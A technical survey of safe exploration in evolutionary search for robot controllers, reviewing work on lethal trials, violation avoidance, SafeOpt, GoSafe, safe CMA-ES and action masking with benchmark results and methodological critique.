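*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) discusses dangerous trials as the problem of safe exploration. Even if the fitness function correctly penalises a cleaning robot for breaking a vase, the search still has to break vases before selection can favour policies that avoid breaking them. Starting from a safe policy doesn't prevent this, because a mutated copy may be unsafe. Lehman argues that a learner seems to need one of three things: an accurate model of the world that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of everything that can go wrong, or an overseer who prevents unsafe actions. All three require either extensive knowledge of the task or human time.

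Studies of dangerous trials usually count the unsafe trials during the search instead of estimating the final policy's violation probability. Kim and colleagues give the search a safety budget, the number of unsafe trials after which it must stop. For medical experiments the budget is usually zero. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues suggest in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) that a laboratory could buy several identical robots and set the budget to the number of robots. A budget set this way is easy to justify but can run out quickly. If 40% of trials are unsafe, a budget of five lasts about 12 trials, a small part of one generation.

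### When each failure removes a robot

Allmendinger and Knowles, in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (2011), imagine robotic capsules that patients will eventually swallow for medical examinations. During development, researchers radio new control software to each capsule and test it. If the software wrecks a capsule, nobody can replace the capsule, so the population is one smaller for the rest of the search.

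They studied this on artificial problems in which each candidate was a string of 50 bits. They drew 1,000 random strings, started the search with the best 30, and treated any string that scored below the 250th best as lethal, so about three-quarters of random strings were lethal. Each search lasted up to 200 generations, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

The table shows the best score found on a hard version of the problem, where each bit interacted with ten others and a few bits had far more influence than the rest. Every algorithm changed one bit at a time and did not recombine parents.

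| Algorithm | No lethal trials | Lethal trials |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hill-climbers | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| Genetic algorithm, parents chosen at random | 0.732 | 0.692 |
| Genetic algorithm, parents chosen as the best of four | 0.728 | 0.707 |
| Genetic algorithm, only the best candidate reproduces | 0.721 | 0.710 |

Lethal trials completely reversed the ranking of the search methods. Each hill-climber mutates its own candidate and keeps the mutant if it is at least as good, so the population stays varied. Variety normally helps a search avoid poor local optima, but here it led candidates into lethal regions and used up the population.

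Other kinds of randomness were similarly harmful. When the algorithm in the third row recombined half of its pairs of parents, its score with lethal trials fell from 0.707 to 0.694. When it changed two bits instead of one, the score fell to 0.677. Giving every bit a 1 in 50 chance of changing lowered the score to 0.690. This changes only one bit on average, but about one in eight of the children that differ from their parent have three or more changes, and those children are more likely to be lethal.

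A designer who tunes a search in simulation, where failures do no damage, may therefore choose the wrong settings for real equipment. Allmendinger and Knowles also found that, with 6,000 trials in total, a large population with few generations did better than a small one with many. They recommend buying more hardware at the start instead of running a longer search. But they judged the searches by the best score, not by how many capsules each one destroyed.

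In these experiments, a lethal candidate is one with a low score, so improving the score also moves the search away from danger. If a robot gets more reward by passing close to a hazard, however, strong selection for reward could increase the losses.

### Screening candidates before a trial

To avoid unsafe trials, an evolutionary algorithm can compare each new candidate with those already tested. If the nearest tested candidate was unsafe, the algorithm discards the new one and generates another. Kaji, Ikeda and Kita proposed this method, called violation avoidance, in 2009. According to a 2021 survey by Kim and colleagues, it works with any evolutionary algorithm.

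The designer can make this rule more or less cautious by dividing the distance to every safe candidate by a weight. Suppose a new candidate is 1 unit from the nearest safe candidate and 0.8 units from the nearest unsafe one. With a weight of 1, the unsafe one is nearer, so the algorithm rejects the new candidate. With a weight of 2, the distance to the safe one counts as 0.5, so the algorithm accepts it. The weight is another number the designer has to set by hand, and it doesn't correspond to any obvious property of the robot.

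The method can't prevent the first violation, because it has no basis for rejecting a candidate until an earlier one has proved unsafe. It is also likely to work badly for large neural networks. If a genetic algorithm adds independent noise of size $\sigma$ to all $d$ weights of a safe parent, each child is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the parent and $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ from its siblings. With thousands of weights, the parent is almost always nearer than any sibling. Violation avoidance would then accept nearly every child, even if all the siblings tested so far had crashed.

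SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, predicts how safe a candidate will be. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to the test results and gives each untested candidate a predicted value with a margin of error. It also assumes a limit $L$, the Lipschitz constant, on how fast safety can change. A candidate $x'$ counts as safe if some candidate $x$ in the current safe set satisfies

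$$l(x) - L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \ge h,$$

where $l(x)$ is the lower end of the range predicted for $x$ and $h$ is the safety threshold.

Suppose a robot must not touch a hazard, so the threshold on its clearance is zero. The lowest plausible clearance of one policy is 20 centimetres, and clearance changes by at most 50 centimetres per unit of distance between policies. Every policy within 0.4 units of that one is then safe. From the safe set, SafeOpt picks candidates that might be the best or might extend the set, and tests the one with the widest margin of error.

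### Testing evolutionary algorithms as safe optimisers

In their 2022 benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared an evolutionary algorithm using violation avoidance with the same kind of algorithm without it. They also tested four methods based on Gaussian processes: SafeOpt, a variant called Safe-UCB that tests the safe candidate with the highest plausible score, and modified versions of both that need no Lipschitz constant. Each method had 20 runs per setting, and each run started from two or ten safe candidates and had 100 trials.

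The test problems were mathematical functions of two variables, and a trial was unsafe if its score fell below a threshold. The first function has a single peak, and only the top 5% of the area was safe. Violation avoidance was usually only slightly safer than the algorithm that ignored safety. Both evolutionary algorithms had more unsafe trials when they started from ten safe candidates instead of two, but this change also raised their population from two to ten. With a safety budget of zero, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB converged efficiently to the peak.

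The second function has four peaks. In one version, unsafe regions separated all of them, and the methods started from ten safe candidates on two of the lower peaks. The evolutionary algorithms found better solutions than the Gaussian-process methods. Violation avoidance could reach the highest peak, but only by testing unsafe candidates. With a budget of zero violations, it did very badly because its first violation came early. When every starting candidate was on the most isolated peak, no method left it.

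SafeOpt and Safe-UCB made little progress on the second function. Kim and colleagues had set the Lipschitz constant from the steepest slope anywhere in the search area, which was at its edge, so the two methods treated small moves in the much flatter safe regions as risky. A constant that is too low would make the methods approve unsafe candidates.

Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms aren't safe optimisers in general but could become safe with screening. Their results support the claim about screening less well, since the screening they tested made so little difference.

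### Testing policies that might be unsafe

SafeOpt can explore only the safe region connected to its starting policy. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends it by monitoring the robot during each trial. GoSafe first uses safe trials to learn which backup policies can keep the robot safe from which states. It can then test a policy that may be unsafe, and switch to a backup if the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work. If the new policy finishes the trial without a switch, the search can continue from that policy, even if every policy between it and the starting one is unsafe.

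Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe finds the best safe policy overall, with a high probability of no failures during the search. The proof assumes a starting policy that is known to be safe, and limits on how fast reward and safety change with the policy and the starting state. It also assumes that the policy and starting state completely determine what the robot does, so a policy's violation probability from a given start is either 0 or 1. GoSafe instead uses a graded measure of safety, the smallest safety margin during the rollout.

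### Why large networks are difficult

Baumann and colleagues demonstrated GoSafe on a physical pendulum, but applying it to a policy with thousands of weights would be much harder. One difficulty is that SafeOpt normally checks a grid of candidates, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 20 values per parameter, there are 400 candidates for two parameters and 3.2 million for five. For a small network with 142 weights, the number has 185 digits. Later versions of SafeOpt search without a grid.

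Another difficulty is computation. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that the computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of observations. ACERL, the evolution strategy for factory vehicles, used 32,768 rollouts. A Gaussian process with that many observations would need about 35 million times as much computation as one with 100.

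Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with weighted averages of nearby measurements. Their method stores running totals for every place on a map, so adding a measurement takes the same time no matter how many came before. On synthetic grids and real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe places as a Gaussian-process method, without a safety violation. But it needs a finite map on which the effect of every action is known, and the possible weights of a neural network don't form such a map.

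Faster computation also wouldn't enlarge the safe region around each policy. In the clearance example, policies within 0.4 units were safe. Changing each of 10,000 weights by 0.01 moves a policy by $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$ unit. To stay within the safe region, the search could change each weight by only 0.004, and it might need very many trials to find a better policy.

### A safer version of CMA-ES

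Uchida and colleagues combined the two approaches. CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its random noise, proposes candidates as usual. Their version, safe CMA-ES, then moves any candidate that looks unsafe to the nearest point it expects to be safe:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the candidates from the last five generations and find the steepest slope of the predicted safety function. Use this slope as the Lipschitz constant.
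2. Draw a ball around each tested safe candidate. Its radius is the candidate's remaining safety margin divided by that constant.
3. Leave new candidates alone if they fall inside a ball. Move the others to the edge of the nearest one.
4. If some candidates still turn out to be unsafe, raise the constant, which shrinks the balls. If half of them are unsafe, the constant rises by a factor of about 3.2.

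For example, if a candidate has a safety margin of 6 and the steepest slope is 3, the radius is 2. If a new candidate is 5 units away, the method moves it 3 units closer. The method measures these distances relative to the current spread of the noise, so a ball can be longer in directions where the search has adapted to take large steps.

Uchida and colleagues tested it on four mathematical functions in 5 and 20 dimensions, with ten safe starting candidates and 50 runs each. In the first experiment, a candidate was unsafe if its score was worse than the median over the search area. In five dimensions, more than 75% of runs had no unsafe trials. In 20 dimensions, some early violations occurred on two functions, probably because the Gaussian process had too little data. Violation avoidance did not significantly improve on ordinary CMA-ES.

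The second experiment is closer to a conflict between reward and safety, because the best solution was exactly on the safety limit. Safe CMA-ES had a median of zero unsafe trials on every function, while the other versions of CMA-ES kept making unsafe trials. On one 20-dimensional function, Safe CMA-ES needed almost twice as many trials, which is worthwhile if a violation wrecks a robot. With a median of zero, almost half of the runs could still include violations, so this result wouldn't satisfy a designer who can't accept any.

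Safe CMA-ES assumes that it can measure safety without noise and that safety changes gradually. A violation probability estimated from a few rollouts is noisy, and a yes-or-no record of violations changes abruptly. The method therefore needs a graded measure such as clearance, and it doesn't select on violation probability. Uchida and colleagues leave realistic problems and safety functions with jumps to future work.

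### Protecting each policy while it runs

Robinette, Hamilton and Johnson (2023), in *Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms for Safe Learning in Discrete Action Spaces*, allow the search to test any policy but intervene in its actions. They used two kinds of protection, both borrowed from safe reinforcement learning:

- Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The network gives each action a score, and the mask sets the scores of unsafe actions to minus infinity, so their probability is zero.
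- Run-time assurance lets the policy choose, then predicts the next state. If that state is unsafe, a backup controller chooses the action instead.

The genetic algorithm evolved 30 small networks for up to 500 generations, with one rollout per network in each generation. A network's fitness was its return, including a negative reward whenever the protection was triggered. Selection therefore depended on reward and interventions, not on violations. This lets a search learn from near misses without any damage, but it again requires a penalty weight, in this case the size of the negative reward, which Robinette and colleagues chose by trying several values.

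They compared the algorithm with PPO, using the same protection and rewards, on three kinds of task: balancing a pole on a cart that had to stay near the centre, crossing a frozen lake with holes, and filling a knapsack up to a weight limit. These are some of the results for the hardest and more revealing settings:

| Task and protection | Best possible return | Genetic algorithm | PPO | Training time, genetic algorithm | Training time, PPO |
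|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, narrowest limit, run-time assurance | 200 | 158.5 | 199.9 | 13 s | 150 s |
| Pole, narrowest limit, masking | 200 | 200 | 200 | 132 s | 156 s |
| 32 × 32 lake, run-time assurance | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | 55 s | 5.6 h |
| 32 × 32 lake, masking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 s | 1.5 h |
| Knapsack, 50 items, masking | 103 | 94 | 103 | 21 s | 458 s |

Across all settings, the genetic algorithm trained about 55 times faster than PPO on average, with broadly similar returns. Part of the speed difference may come from the stopping rules. The genetic algorithm could stop when its best network had averaged the top score over 30 generations, whereas PPO could stop only when its average score reached the top score. The returns are less certain than they look, because the 500 test rollouts in each setting used the controller from only one of the five training runs.

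The reported share of safe actions was 100% for both methods in every setting, except for the genetic algorithm in the table's first row, where it was 96.1%. Because this is a share of actions rather than rollouts, the share of rollouts with at least one violation could have been anywhere from about 4% to 100%.

### Does the safety come from selection?

During training, much of the safety must come from the mask or the backup controller. The first generation consists of random networks, so nothing else can keep them safe. Both protections depend on what the designer already knows, such as where the holes in the ice are. In Lehman's terms, the designer has supplied the model of the world used to identify catastrophes.

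The source of the finished controllers' safety is less clear. If the protection stayed on during testing, a score of 100% may be little evidence that the networks themselves had learned to act safely. If it was off, they had learned to do so, either from the negative rewards or because safe behaviour also earned more. At least two controllers broke the position limit in testing. One was the controller with 96.1% safe actions. The other was a PPO controller with masking, which crossed the limit in a plotted run although its reported share of safe actions was 100%. This suggests the protection was off or didn't always work. Run-time assurance checks only one step ahead, and by then a cart moving fast towards the limit may have no safe action left.

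The study did not include a genetic algorithm trained without protection, so its results can't separate the two explanations. A better test would train one population with protection and another without it, then run both sets of controllers with protection on and off. If the controllers trained with protection were safe only when it was on, selection would have contributed little to their safety.

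### Lehman's proposals since 2019

Lehman suggested making mutations less likely to turn a safe parent into an unsafe child. Marchesini and colleagues took a step in this direction by scaling mutations according to their effect in unsafe states, although they aimed for a safer final policy and ran all their trials in simulation. Lehman also proposed training models on human interventions to block unsafe actions. Robinette and colleagues block unsafe actions too, but with rules that the designer writes in advance.

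Another proposal was to add deep holes or fragile objects to the standard robot tasks and count the accidents during evolution. Kim and colleagues' benchmark and Uchida and colleagues' work both count unsafe trials, but on mathematical functions instead of robots. Evidence from real equipment may also be missing from the literature because, as Lehman points out, researchers build guard-rails for each robot as they need them and are unlikely to report the damage when a robot breaks.

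### What simulation moves elsewhere

Most researchers avoid the problem by evolving policies in simulation, where the 398 violations in the first example would do no harm. The resulting policies can still be dangerous in the real world because it differs from the simulator. Cao and colleagues blame such differences for the crashes of their verified quadrotor policies.

Simulation also shifts work to whoever builds the simulator. To show which policies are dangerous, the simulator has to be accurate when the robot is about to tip over or lose its grip. Measurements from safe operation may provide little information about those conditions, and collecting better measurements can put the equipment at risk.

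Lehman gives the example of a robot that walks well in simulation but less well on hardware. The designer may want to continue the search on the real robot, but each mutation that might restore its performance might also make it fall. With 30 mutated copies of the policy per generation and a 5% chance of a fall in each trial, the robot would fall an average of 1.5 times per generation.
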